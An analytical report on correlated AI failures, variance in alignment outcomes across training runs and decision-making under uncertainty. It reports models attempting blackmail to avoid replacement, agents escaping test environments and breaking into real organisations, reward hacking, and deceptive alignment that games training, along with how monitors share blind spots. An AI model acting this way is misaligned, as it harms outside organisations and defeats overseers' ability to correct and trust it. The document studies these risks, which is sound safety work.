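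*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company tended to agree more, but so did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies.

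Agreement of this kind is a problem for developers who use one AI system to check another. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge whether other models' answers were correct, without showing the judges the right answers. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model from Alibaba marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of the answers from a Llama model made by Meta, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

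Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with models of similar ability from other developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. If that continues, another company's model will become a less independent check just as people rely more on AI for checking.

How much of this agreement is excessive depends on what it is compared with. Kim and colleagues got 33% by assuming that models are equally likely to pick any wrong answer, while Tieman and Markou's correction allows for some wrong answers being more likely than others. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo (2026) argues that any measure of excess agreement depends on what the researcher would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions they compare. C's epistemic share similarly depended on which unknowns were treated as facts.

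### Shared difficulty or shared training?

Two models can make the same mistake because they learned it from the same data, or because the question is hard in a way that would mislead almost anyone. A 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson shows how strong the second effect can be. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities each wrote their own version of a missile-warning program without communicating, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Many of the shared failures involved the same geometric calculations.

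Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. Of 69 attempts using models from several companies, 48 produced a program that passed 200 preliminary tests. On a million further inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. The most common error was again geometric. Many programs used the circle through three points when they needed the smallest circle containing them. People who had never shared training data also failed together on geometry, so common training can't explain all of the agents' shared failures.

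Taking the majority answer from three programs still helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131. But one bad program accounted for 56% of all the failures, and without it the single-program average would have been about 173. Much of the gain therefore came from outvoting that program, which a developer could also have found by testing.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of tasks, with 224 programming problems and twelve models. Majority voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Using different models helped more than using different programming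 languages or instructions.

In their tests, stronger models failed in more distinctive ways than weaker ones, the opposite of what Kim and Goel found on multiple-choice questions. So it isn't yet clear that more capable systems will share more of their mistakes on every kind of task.

Correlations are higher in forecasting but harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. It suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures as possible causes. But the errors of three forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have a correlation of 1, because all three would be too low whenever the event happened and too high whenever it didn't. Some of the measured correlation may therefore come from events that nobody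 could have predicted.

Copies of one model provide even less diversity. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of the same model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A company that runs thousands of copies of its model should not treat them as thousands of separate chances to notice a problem.

### Shared dispositions

A wrong answer on a benchmark is weak evidence of whether a system would try to gain power. *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 Anthropic study, offers more direct evidence. Anthropic put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at simulated companies. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in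 79%.

These figures show that models from different companies can respond to the same pressure in the same harmful way. They are not estimates of how often models would blackmail people in ordinary use, because Anthropic deliberately left the models few other ways to protect their goals. With rates this high, all five of these models would attempt blackmail in 47% of cases even if their runs were independent, so no further common cause is needed for them to do it together.

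The similarity could still have a common origin. Developers train on much of the same public text, and according to *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026), they routinely train open models on the outputs of a few leading ones. DeepSeek used its R1 model to train versions of Qwen and Llama, and people have trained open models from five developers on text attributed to Claude Opus 4.5. An undesirable behavior in one leading model could therefore spread to many models from other developers.

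The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that separately developed models may share weaknesses, and that when many services depend on one model, a single fault can affect them all. A series of accidents in 2026 showed that a supplier outside the AI companies can also create this kind of dependence.

### The cyber-test incidents of 2026

Irregular is an Israeli start-up that tests how well AI models can hack. It typically tells a model to attack a target inside an isolated test environment. In several of its tests in 2026, the environment was connected to the internet by mistake, and models broke into the systems of real organisations.

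Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with Irregular for leaving machines that ran Claude open to the internet, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026). *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) reports that Meta attributed its own incident to a misconfiguration by Irregular, and that Irregular called it the same problem Anthropic had disclosed the week before.

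*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular itself connected Google's breach to those at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, saying they were all one issue. The firm had told the four companies in late July, but they disclosed their incidents separately, with Google last.

OpenAI had two incidents. In the one involving Irregular, a model attacked a real website that had the same name as its fictional target, as The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* recounts. In the other, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment without any such mistake by a tester and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models.

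| Incident | Who connects it to Irregular | Shared cause | Shared disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three organisations | Anthropic and Irregular | Yes, the testing error | Weak evidence |
| Meta, one outside service | Meta and Irregular | Yes, the same error | Weak evidence |
| Google | Irregular | Yes, according to Irregular | Too little detail to judge |
| OpenAI, website | Irregular | Yes, according to Irregular | Weak evidence |
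| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Nobody | No | Can't be judged from one developer |

The first four rows are a clear example of a common-cause failure, because one firm's mistake removed the same protection from four developers' tests. The mistake was in the testing environment, so it doesn't show that the models shared a flaw.

Irregular's chief executive said that after the mistake, the models made matters worse by acting in powerful and unexpected ways. But the testers had told them to attack something, and had told at least the Claude models that they had no internet access. According to Reuters' *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target, while another Claude model stopped when it recognised that its target was real. The models may share a tendency to continue a task without checking whether it is still safe, but these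 cases are poor evidence that they share a desire for power.

Measuring such a tendency requires knowing how often models with internet access left outside systems alone. *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson) reports a handful of breaches in Anthropic's 141,006 cyber evaluations. That total can't give the rate because it includes tests in which the model had no internet access.

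The common cause also affects how much the incidents should change a forecaster's estimates. Suppose C thinks such a breach is twice as likely in the hard world as in the easier one. If C treats the four developers' incidents as independent evidence, C's credence in the hard world rises from 25% to 84%, and C's estimated risk of catastrophe rises from 20% to 56%. If C treats them as one piece of evidence, the estimates rise only to 40% and 29%. C's estimates should be much closer to the lower figures, and C might reasonably not update at all if any capable model would have followed the same instructions.

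The Hugging Face breach is more relevant to how failures spread. Many developers use models hosted by the company, so an attacker who tampered with those models could harm several developers at once. Reuters describes a breach of the company's infrastructure but does not report tampering with the models.

Information about failures can also spread and reduce the danger. If someone notices a failure at one company and makes it public, the others may have time to fix the same problem. Gallagher and colleagues report that Anthropic found its breaches, which went back to April, only when it audited its tests after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

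### What diversity would protect against

If a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, using different methods reduces the risk only if those methods are safer. If five developers share one method with a 20% chance of a fatal flaw, the risk of catastrophe is 20%. If they use five unrelated methods with the same chance each, the risk is 67%. Each of the five methods would need to have about a 4.4% chance of a fatal flaw to bring the total back to 20%.

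This is an argument for having every developer adopt the safest known method, even though that makes their failures more correlated. The argument is weaker if nobody knows which method is safest, since trying several is one way to find out. Developers can do much of this testing on systems too weak to cause a catastrophe.

Diversity helps if other AI systems could contain the one that failed. If a catastrophe required at least three of the five systems to fail, the risk would be 20% with one shared method and 5.8% with five independent ones. For C, having several developers would lower the risk only to 19%, because most of their systems would probably fail in the hard world.

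Using different methods could lose its benefit if one system's failure can spread to the others. Suppose five systems each have a 20% chance of failing independently, but there is a 30% chance that the first failure causes all the others to fail. The chance that all five fail is then about 20%, the same as with one shared method. Spread also raises each developer's own chance of failure from 20% to 34%, whereas a common cause in the beta-factor model changes only how failures cluster. A forecaster who gives 20% per developer should therefore say whether that includes attacks by other companies' systems.

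Even when one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, a developer can benefit from diversity in its own safeguards. Suppose a monitoring model misses 10% of dangerous actions. If a second monitor from another company has the same miss rate and its misses are independent, the two together miss 1%. If a tenth of each monitor's misses come from a shared blind spot, the pair misses about 1.8%, which is nearly twice as many as independent monitors would miss but far fewer than one monitor alone.

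## How much alignment outcomes vary between training runs

Models differ partly because developers use different data and methods, but even two models that one developer trains from exactly the same recipe will come out somewhat different. If one were aligned and the other were not, that difference would be the clearest candidate for an effect of chance on alignment, because the developer could repeat the run and count how often it produces a misaligned model. That rate would be a frequency in Kaplan and Garrick's sense.

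### What differs between two runs

A language model begins as a large set of random numbers, called weights, which training gradually adjusts. Two runs of the same recipe usually start from different weights and go through the training examples in a different order. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task many times with some randomness in its choice of words, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores, so a trick that turns up early in one run may turn up late in another, or never. Rounding errors also differ between runs, because chips working in parallel don't always add numbers in the same order.

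Changing only the initial weights or only the data order seems to make training runs differ nearly as much as changing both. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compares the final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, in groups of five small models. The standard deviation was 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied. If the variances from the two sources added, varying both would have given a standard deviation of about 0.0105. Five runs per group are too few for precise figures.

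A seed is the number that determines a run's random choices, but using the same seed may not reproduce the run. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) repeated a small model's pre-training (the first stage, in which it learns to predict text) twice, with the same initial weights and data order but different hardware. After safety training, they compared which harmful requests each model answered. The repeats were barely more similar to the original, or to each other, than models with different seeds were.

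Nobody knows how to tell from a seed whether the run will go well, so the uncertainty is aleatory by Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's definition. One could still call it ignorance, since rounding errors have physical causes. Seeds are arbitrary numbers, so there is no reason to expect seed 3 to behave differently from seed 7. Credences about the runs should therefore be exchangeable, as de Finetti's theorem requires.

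Suppose the three analysts' 20% is the probability that a run of a certain recipe produces a misaligned model. The probability that two runs of the recipe differ, with one model aligned and the other misaligned, is

P(two runs differ) = 2 × E[p(1 − p)]

The probability that training the same recipe twice produces one aligned and one misaligned model is twice the aleatory part of the variance. It is 32% for Analyst A, 18.5% for C and zero for B, so a developer who got this result would have proved B wrong.

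Once training ends, the model's alignment is fixed, like the result of the covered coin toss, but its behaviour still varies because it usually picks its words partly at random. It has a fixed tendency to refuse a given request, and testers need several tries to measure that tendency. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that testing a model only once on each harmful request misclassifies 7.6% of requests.

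### Models with the same score can generalise differently

The best-known early evidence comes from McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. In 100 separate runs, they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, by training it further on the same data to decide whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small final layer.

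All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test, which resembles the training data. McCoy and colleagues then tried sentences that expose the shortcut of answering "yes" whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor, and accuracy on questions of this type ranged from 0% to 66%. The models were reasonably consistent on five of the six main categories of question, so a tester who left out the sixth would have missed most of the variation.

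*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that, among the same 100 models, those that relied on the shortcut and those that used grammar lay in separate basins. A basin is a region of possible weights where the training error is low.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training recipe underspecified if it can produce many different models that score equally well on data like the training data. The random seed may then determine how the model behaves on other kinds of data. Alignment could be underspecified in this way, because a model that shares its developers' goals and one that only behaves well during tests might get the same score.

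Some of the spread in scores between training runs comes from the limited set of test questions rather than from real differences between the models. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets and Distributions* (2023) reports fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. The smaller version's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but the estimate for unlimited questions was only 0.21 points, so most of the spread came from the limited test set. For the larger version, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so nearly all of the spread reflected real differences between the models.

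### Repeated pre-training runs

Repeating pre-training takes far more compute than repeating fine-tuning. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers 50 pre-training runs, with ten seeds at each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent between seeds. Only two runs, both among the largest models, fell more than two standard deviations from the average for their size, and both had sudden jumps in loss during training.

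The models agreed much less on individual questions. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two models trained from different seeds typically scored about 0.5. Some measures of gender bias also varied a lot, although van der Wal and colleagues suspect the tests were unreliable.

Other abilities appear with only some seeds. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, used between 80 and 250 seeds per setting. In one experiment, they reset part of a small Qwen model and trained it further on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions, repeating this with 80 seeds. When a tenth of the data was multiple-choice questions, the models split into two groups. One group scored near 0% because it had not learned to give answers in the right format, and the other scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing.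 A model three times larger learned the format with every seed.

In another experiment, small models learned from scratch to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a shortcut based on word order. Models with three layers scored around 70% on sentences where the two rules gave different answers, so they didn't apply either rule consistently. With six layers, most models scored 100% and some scored 0%. The larger models applied a rule more consistently, but the random seed still determined which one they learned.

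Averages and ordinary training measures can hide a split like this. An average of 70% could mean that every model is right 70% of the time, or that 30% of the models are always wrong and the rest are always right. In the multiple-choice experiment, the distribution of training loss across the 80 seeds had one smooth peak, so it did not reveal the two groups.

### Differences in safety behaviour

Several studies since 2025 have measured harmful or unwanted behaviour across seeds. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on harmless instructions, which can weaken a model's earlier safety training. Chang and colleagues trained 150 models from 25 sets of pre-training data, with three pre-training seeds for each set and two safety-training seeds for each resulting model.

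*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) examines whether reward hacking leads to emergent misalignment. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In emergent misalignment, training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour causes bad behaviour in unrelated situations. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares two reinforcement-learning objectives by how much a model's behaviour depends on its written reasoning.

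| Source | Runs | Measure | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraser and colleagues | 5 seeds for each of 4 pairings of model and data | Share of 440 unsafe requests fulfilled | 73% to 82% in the widest case |
| Chang and colleagues | 150 models | Correlation between two models in which harmful requests they answer | 0.98 if only the safety-training seed differs, 0.81 if the pre-training seed does too |
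| Golechha and colleagues | 2 seeds per model | Misaligned behaviour of one 7-billion-parameter model | 12.8% and 10.0% overall; 65% and 39% on one test |
| *Why2Speak* | 3 seeds per objective | Dependence of behaviour on reasoning | −0.07 to +0.11 for one objective, +0.06 to +0.11 for the other |

The direction of an effect was often the same across seeds. In Fraser and colleagues' main experiment, fine-tuning made every model more harmful with every seed. In the Golechha experiment that produced the figures in the table, two models learned to hack with both seeds and two others learned with neither. The size of an effect was less predictable, and for one objective in *Why2Speak* even the sign changed between seeds.

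Overall scores can also mislead. The model with 12.8% misaligned behaviour got most of that score from a single test, Frame Colleague. Golechha and colleagues list figures for three other tests, and the model from the other run behaved worse on all three. With only two runs, they could not say which result was typical.

Chang and colleagues come closest to separating the variation due to the training recipe from the variation due to chance. They measured how often each model answered harmful requests and found that the choice of pre-training data accounted for 49% of the variance between models, the pre-training run for 32%, and the safety-training seed for 19%. About half the variance therefore came from chance, but this estimate is very uncertain, with the data's share anywhere from 12% to 70%. The result also depends on the 25 datasets used, because more varied datasets would have reduced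 the share due to chance.

Differences between studies are even harder to interpret. In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) trained two larger models that learned to hack their tasks but scored close to zero on misalignment tests. They describe the Golechha results as varying widely between seeds, and acknowledge that they may have tried too few seeds. A reader commented that several earlier attempts to produce emergent misalignment through reward hacking had failed and gone unpublished. If so, the published experiments overstate how often reward hacking produces emergent misalignment.

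Some of the variation between studies comes from their methods rather than from random seeds. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes misaligned models that seemed to recover after only a few good examples, but differences in response length explained most of the effect. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn that measured rates of emergent misalignment also depend on the test questions, the model judging the answers, and the score cutoff for misalignment.

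### What nobody has measured

Nobody has published a set of repeated runs for a frontier model, because each run is expensive. Chang and colleagues' models had at most 1 billion parameters. The largest set of repeated pre-training runs that van der Wal and colleagues mention had ten models with 7 billion parameters each.

It's hard to extrapolate from these small models. Zhao's larger models learned the multiple-choice format more reliably, but the larger version of BERT varied more between runs than the smaller one. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, changing the pre-training seed affected which requests the models answered about as much at 1 billion parameters as at 150 million. The behaviours in these studies are also much simpler than a plan to take power, which small models could not carry out.

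Repeating an experiment only a few times can easily miss uncommon failures. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports the mean of three runs for most of its experiments, which is more than many studies do. But if 5% of runs went badly wrong, all three would look fine 86% of the time, and it would take 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A developer who trains a frontier model once and finds it well behaved has learned something about that model, but very little about how often the same training process would fail.

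### Do early accidents decide the outcome?

In the 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger considers two ways training might work. If path dependence is high, the final model depends heavily on what happened along the way, so an accident early in training can change the result. If path dependence is low, training produces much the same model whatever path it takes. Hubinger thinks both are plausible, because researchers know little about which models training will favour among those that fit the data.

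He uses the contrast to estimate the risk of deceptive alignment, in which a model has goals of its own and behaves well during training to keep training from changing them. When path dependence is high, the order of events matters. The model first learns a proxy goal, a rough substitute for the one its developers intended. Further training improves both the goal and the model's understanding of the world. If the goal becomes correct first, the model ends up aligned.

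A model may come to understand the training process while its goal is still wrong. If it also cares about the long term, it can then get high scores by pretending to have the intended goal, so training does little to correct the real one. Small chance differences between runs could affect whether the model acquires the intended goal before it understands training, so the same recipe might produce a deceptive model in some runs and an aligned one in others.

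With low path dependence, the order matters much less, and the outcome depends on which kind of model the training process favours overall. It plausibly favours simple models. A great many goals would give a model a reason to pretend to share the developers' goals, while only a narrow set matches what the developers intended. Hubinger argues that a simple wrong goal may therefore be easier to find than the right one. One objection is that a deceptive model must also represent the intended goal in order to imitate it, so it may not be simpler. Either way, nearly all runs of a given recipe would have the same result.

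High path dependence therefore leads to a position like A's or C's, where each run has its own chance of going wrong. Low path dependence leads to one like B's, where an unknown fact about the training recipe determines how every run turns out. Every run could then be bad, but we could learn much more about the rest by carefully studying one.

The evidence is mixed. The BERT models and Zhao's grammar experiment look like high path dependence, since runs on the same data ended with different rules. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found results closer to low path dependence. They fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice, which also made it misbehave on other subjects, and tried several learning-rate schedules. No schedule produced a clearly better-aligned model that had learned the advice equally well. However, they tested schedules on only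 one model and one dataset, and changing the schedule differs from changing the random seed.

Chance outcomes of training may also be partly predictable. *SimHack* (2026) presents a method for forecasting when reward hacking will begin by using a simulation instead of the full reinforcement-learning run. The forecasts remained useful when the researchers changed the order of the prompts, which a seed would normally determine. If such forecasts became reliable, some uncertainty that developers must now treat as chance would become epistemic.

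Some properties of a model are probably more path-dependent than others. In the PolyPythias runs, overall accuracy was similar for most seeds, but individual answers often differed. Training scores can't distinguish a deceptively aligned model from an aligned one, so deceptive alignment may vary between runs. But every run could turn out the same way if training strongly favours one of the two for another reason, such as simplicity.

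### Retraining until a model passes

Suppose a developer audits each new model before release. The audit catches 90% of misaligned models and wrongly rejects 10% of aligned ones. If a model fails, the developer discards it and trains another from the same recipe with a new seed, repeating this until one passes.

If each run has an independent 20% chance of producing a misaligned model, as A believes, then 0.20 × 0.10 = 2% of runs produce a misaligned model that passes. Another 0.80 × 0.90 = 72% produce an aligned model that passes. The released model is therefore misaligned with probability 0.02 / 0.74, or 2.7%, regardless of how many earlier models were rejected.

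B has credence 0.20 that every run of the recipe produces a misaligned model and 0.80 that none does. If the recipe is bad, the developer keeps training misaligned models until the audit misses one, and if it is good, an aligned model eventually passes. Overall, the released model is misaligned with probability 20%, the same as it would be without the audit.

The number of rejections shows B where the risk lies. If the first model passes, B's probability that it is misaligned is 2.7%, the same as A's. If the first two models fail and the third passes, the calculation is

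(0.20 × 0.9² × 0.1) / (0.20 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.80 × 0.1² × 0.9) = 0.0162 / 0.0234 = 69%

Two rejections in a row are much more likely with a bad recipe than with a good one, and they are stronger evidence against the recipe than the final pass is for it. The table's figures for C assume the same hard and easier worlds as before.

| Analyst | Passes first time | Passes after one rejection | Passes after two rejections | Average over all releases |
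|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| B | 2.7% | 20% | 69% | 20% |
| C | 2.7% | 7.1% | 13% | 4.7% |

C's average stays fairly low because about a third of runs produce a good model even in the hard world, and the audit usually picks one of those.

These figures assume that the audit's errors are independent between runs, so each new misaligned model has a 10% chance of passing. That may be false if the models share a flaw. Suppose instead that the audit either catches every misaligned model from this recipe (credence 0.90) or misses them all (0.10), while its mistaken rejections of good models remain independent. B's figure for a released model then falls to 0.02 / 0.82, or 2.4%, because if a bad recipe fails the audit once, it will fail every time, and the developer will never get a model to release. Much of the danger in B's case therefore comes from retraining until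 a misaligned model passes by chance.

The calculation for A also requires the runs to be independent. A developer would be tempted to keep the expensive pre-trained model and repeat only the safety training. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, models made that way answered nearly the same harmful requests, with a correlation of 0.98. If misalignment also came from pre-training, a developer who did this would face something close to B's 20%, even if complete runs varied as much as A believes.

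## When the split changes a decision

A developer who must either release a model or scrap it, and can learn nothing more before choosing, can ignore the split between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty. Suppose the developer scores a safe deployment at +1, a catastrophe at −10 and holding back at 0. If the chance of catastrophe is p, the average score from deploying is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−10) = 1 − 11p

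A developer who doesn't know p has to average this over the chances that seem possible. The formula is a straight line in p, so the average is 1 − 11m, where m is the mean. Analysts A, B and C all have a mean of 0.20, so deploying is worth −1.2 to each of them, and all three decide not to deploy. With these scores, deploying is worthwhile only if the mean is below 1/11, or about 9%.

Other scores would move that threshold, but the three analysts would still agree with one another. They agree on any final choice whose score depends only on whether one particular catastrophe happens, as long as nobody can learn anything useful before making it. (Choices about backup safeguards are different, because the chance that several fail together depends on more than the mean.)

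### Why nuclear regulators compare means

US nuclear regulators also start from the mean. When a plant's owner asks to change how the plant is built or run, the NRC looks at how much the change would add to the yearly frequency of core damage. It will consider an increase of less than 1 in a million per reactor per year without requiring a figure for the plant's total frequency. It will consider an increase of up to 1 in 100,000 only if the total is below 1 in 10,000, and it would not normally consider a larger increase. The limits for a large early release of radioactive material are ten times stricter.

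A reactor study produces a distribution of possible frequencies, and Drouin and colleagues tell analysts to compare its mean with these limits. They cite a 1997 NRC staff paper which found that the mean in a typical study lies at about the 70th to 80th percentile. The mean is therefore more cautious than the median, and analysts usually think the true frequency is probably below the mean, just as B and C think the true chance is probably below 20%.

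Drouin and colleagues concede that the mean, like any single figure, loses some of the information in the distribution. The NRC partly compensates by keeping the boundaries between acceptable and unacceptable changes deliberately blurry, reviewing an application more closely as the result nears a limit, and not deciding on the numbers alone. It also expects plants to keep several independent layers of protection. Comparing means is the easiest part of this approach to copy, but an AI regulator who copied only that would lack the other safeguards.

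### What it is worth to find out first

The three analysts stop agreeing if they can learn the true chance before they decide.

| Analyst | What they might learn | What they would then do | Value of learning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The chance is 0.20, as expected | Hold back | 0 |
| B | The chance is 0 (credence 0.80) or 1 (0.20) | Deploy if it is 0 | 0.80 |
| C | The chance is 0.05 (credence 0.75) or 0.65 (0.25) | Deploy if it is 0.05 | 0.34 |

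In C's easier world, deploying is worth 1 − 11 × 0.05, or 0.45. In the hard world it is worth −6.15, so C holds back and scores 0. The average is 0.75 × 0.45 + 0.25 × 0, or about 0.34. Without the information, C would have held back in both worlds and scored 0, so the value of information (the expected gain from learning something before deciding) is the full 0.34.

C's 0.34 is the value of learning how hard alignment is. If C attributed the remaining uncertainty to unknown facts and could learn those too, the value would rise to B's 0.80. C therefore has to say what a study would reveal before valuing it.

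The value also depends on the stakes, and many people would say an existential catastrophe is far more than ten times as bad as a safe deployment is good.

| Score for catastrophe | Choice without research | Value to A | Value to B | Value to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | Deploy | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| −10 | Hold back | 0 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| −100 | Hold back | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |

At −100, deploying makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is below about 1%. The chance is 5% even in C's easier world, so C would not deploy in either world. C therefore gains nothing by learning which world this is, although 42% of C's uncertainty is epistemic. To change C's decision, researchers would have to make the easier world safer or find out what its 5% chance depends on.

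Real research gives imperfect answers. With a catastrophe at −10, a study that identifies C's world correctly 90% of the time is worth 0.15 to C, less than half the value of a perfect study. A study that is right only 80% of the time is worth nothing to C, because even after an encouraging result C would put the risk at 9.6%, just over the threshold, and would still hold back. The study has to be right at least 82% of the time to be useful to C, and at least 71% of the time to be useful to B.

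Research also takes time. Suppose each year of waiting reduces the benefit of a safe deployment by 10% but leaves the harm from a catastrophe unchanged.

| Years until the answer | Value to A | Value to B | Value to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.38 | 0 |

After seven years the benefit has fallen by about half and no longer justifies a 5% risk, even in the easier world. If the research also costs something, A should never pay for it. At a cost of 0.5, B should pay for it only if the answer comes within about four years.

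These figures assume that nothing bad happens while the developer waits. Suppose instead that a less careful rival has a 50% chance of deploying a system with a 40% chance of catastrophe, and that deploying first would prevent this. Holding back then scores −1.7 on average, which is worse than the −1.2 from deploying. All three analysts would deploy at a risk of 20%, unless they could learn more before the rival acted.

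### How far the estimate could move

In 1995, Veneziano reached a more general result for earthquake hazard, which the National Research Council panel reports in its criticism of the seismologists' guidance. If little new evidence will arrive during a project's life, the mean hazard will stay about the same, and the decision should depend only on today's mean. If the mean could change, the decision should also depend on how much it could change. That depends on how much of the total uncertainty future evidence could explain, which may be much less than analysts label epistemic today.

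If researchers are going to find out how hard alignment is, C can expect a large change in C's estimate, up or down, while A expects no change in A's. C still can't expect the estimate to rise or fall on average, because if C expected it to rise, C should raise it now.

This matters when a rise in the estimate would cost more than a fall would save. In the panel's example, a building's estimated hazard later rises above a legal limit, and the owner has to pay for expensive strengthening. The owner would have gained little if the estimate had fallen.

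Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose a regulator requires a containment system for any AI model whose estimated risk is above 30%. Building the system in from the start costs 1, and adding it later costs 8. All three analysts estimate the risk at 20%, so the rule doesn't require the system today.

| Analyst | Chance that the estimate later exceeds 30% | Expected cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
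|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0 | Wait |
| B | 20% | 1.6 | Build now |
| C | 25% | 2.0 | Build now |

C has a stronger reason to build now than B does, even though B's uncertainty is entirely epistemic and C's is only 42% epistemic. C's estimate is more likely to cross the limit, and the cost is the same however far above the limit it goes. If nobody will learn how hard alignment is while the model is in use, none of the estimates will change and all three analysts should wait.

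Veneziano's rule doesn't depend on how uncertainties are labelled. Like the earlier study of a cracked weld, *Robustness of Decision Insights Under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications* (2013) warns that relabelling can affect decisions, and it calls for a defensible basis for the labels if the distinction is real. An analyst who follows Veneziano can forecast how the estimate might change without having to justify any labels.

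The panel thought such forecasts would take even more analysis than the seismologists' guidance required, and did not recommend them even for critical facilities. Instead, it suggested showing each expert's mean curve, since the whole field might later agree with one of the experts. It admitted that this was not entirely satisfactory, because new evidence may not prove any of today's experts right.

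### What would a slowdown buy?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to advance alignment. His proposal would let training continue, but companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model and let outside evaluators confirm that they have.

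He thinks a pause made little sense when people first proposed one in 2023, because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers could learn little from them about the dangers of later systems. He considers current models an excellent source of information about those dangers. In the terms of the tables above, a year of delay would have produced little information in 2023 and would produce much more now.

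The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the ways Amodei would use the time: better "operational excellence", alignment work, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and more testing. Testing and interpretability mostly reveal facts about models, which B and C would wait for and A wouldn't. Alignment work can also lower the chance of catastrophe, which would help all three. If two years of work cut A's chance from 20% to 5%, A would deploy and gain 0.45, even though it had learned nothing about how hard alignment was to begin with.

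In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He says the risk depends on the choices of developers and governments, and that the right choices could make it very small. This contradicts A only if A thinks the chance will be 20% whatever anyone does. A's 20% could equally be the chance given the effort A expects developers to make.

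In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a reply from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) doubts that people are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI systems speed up the research. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement would probably be needed too.

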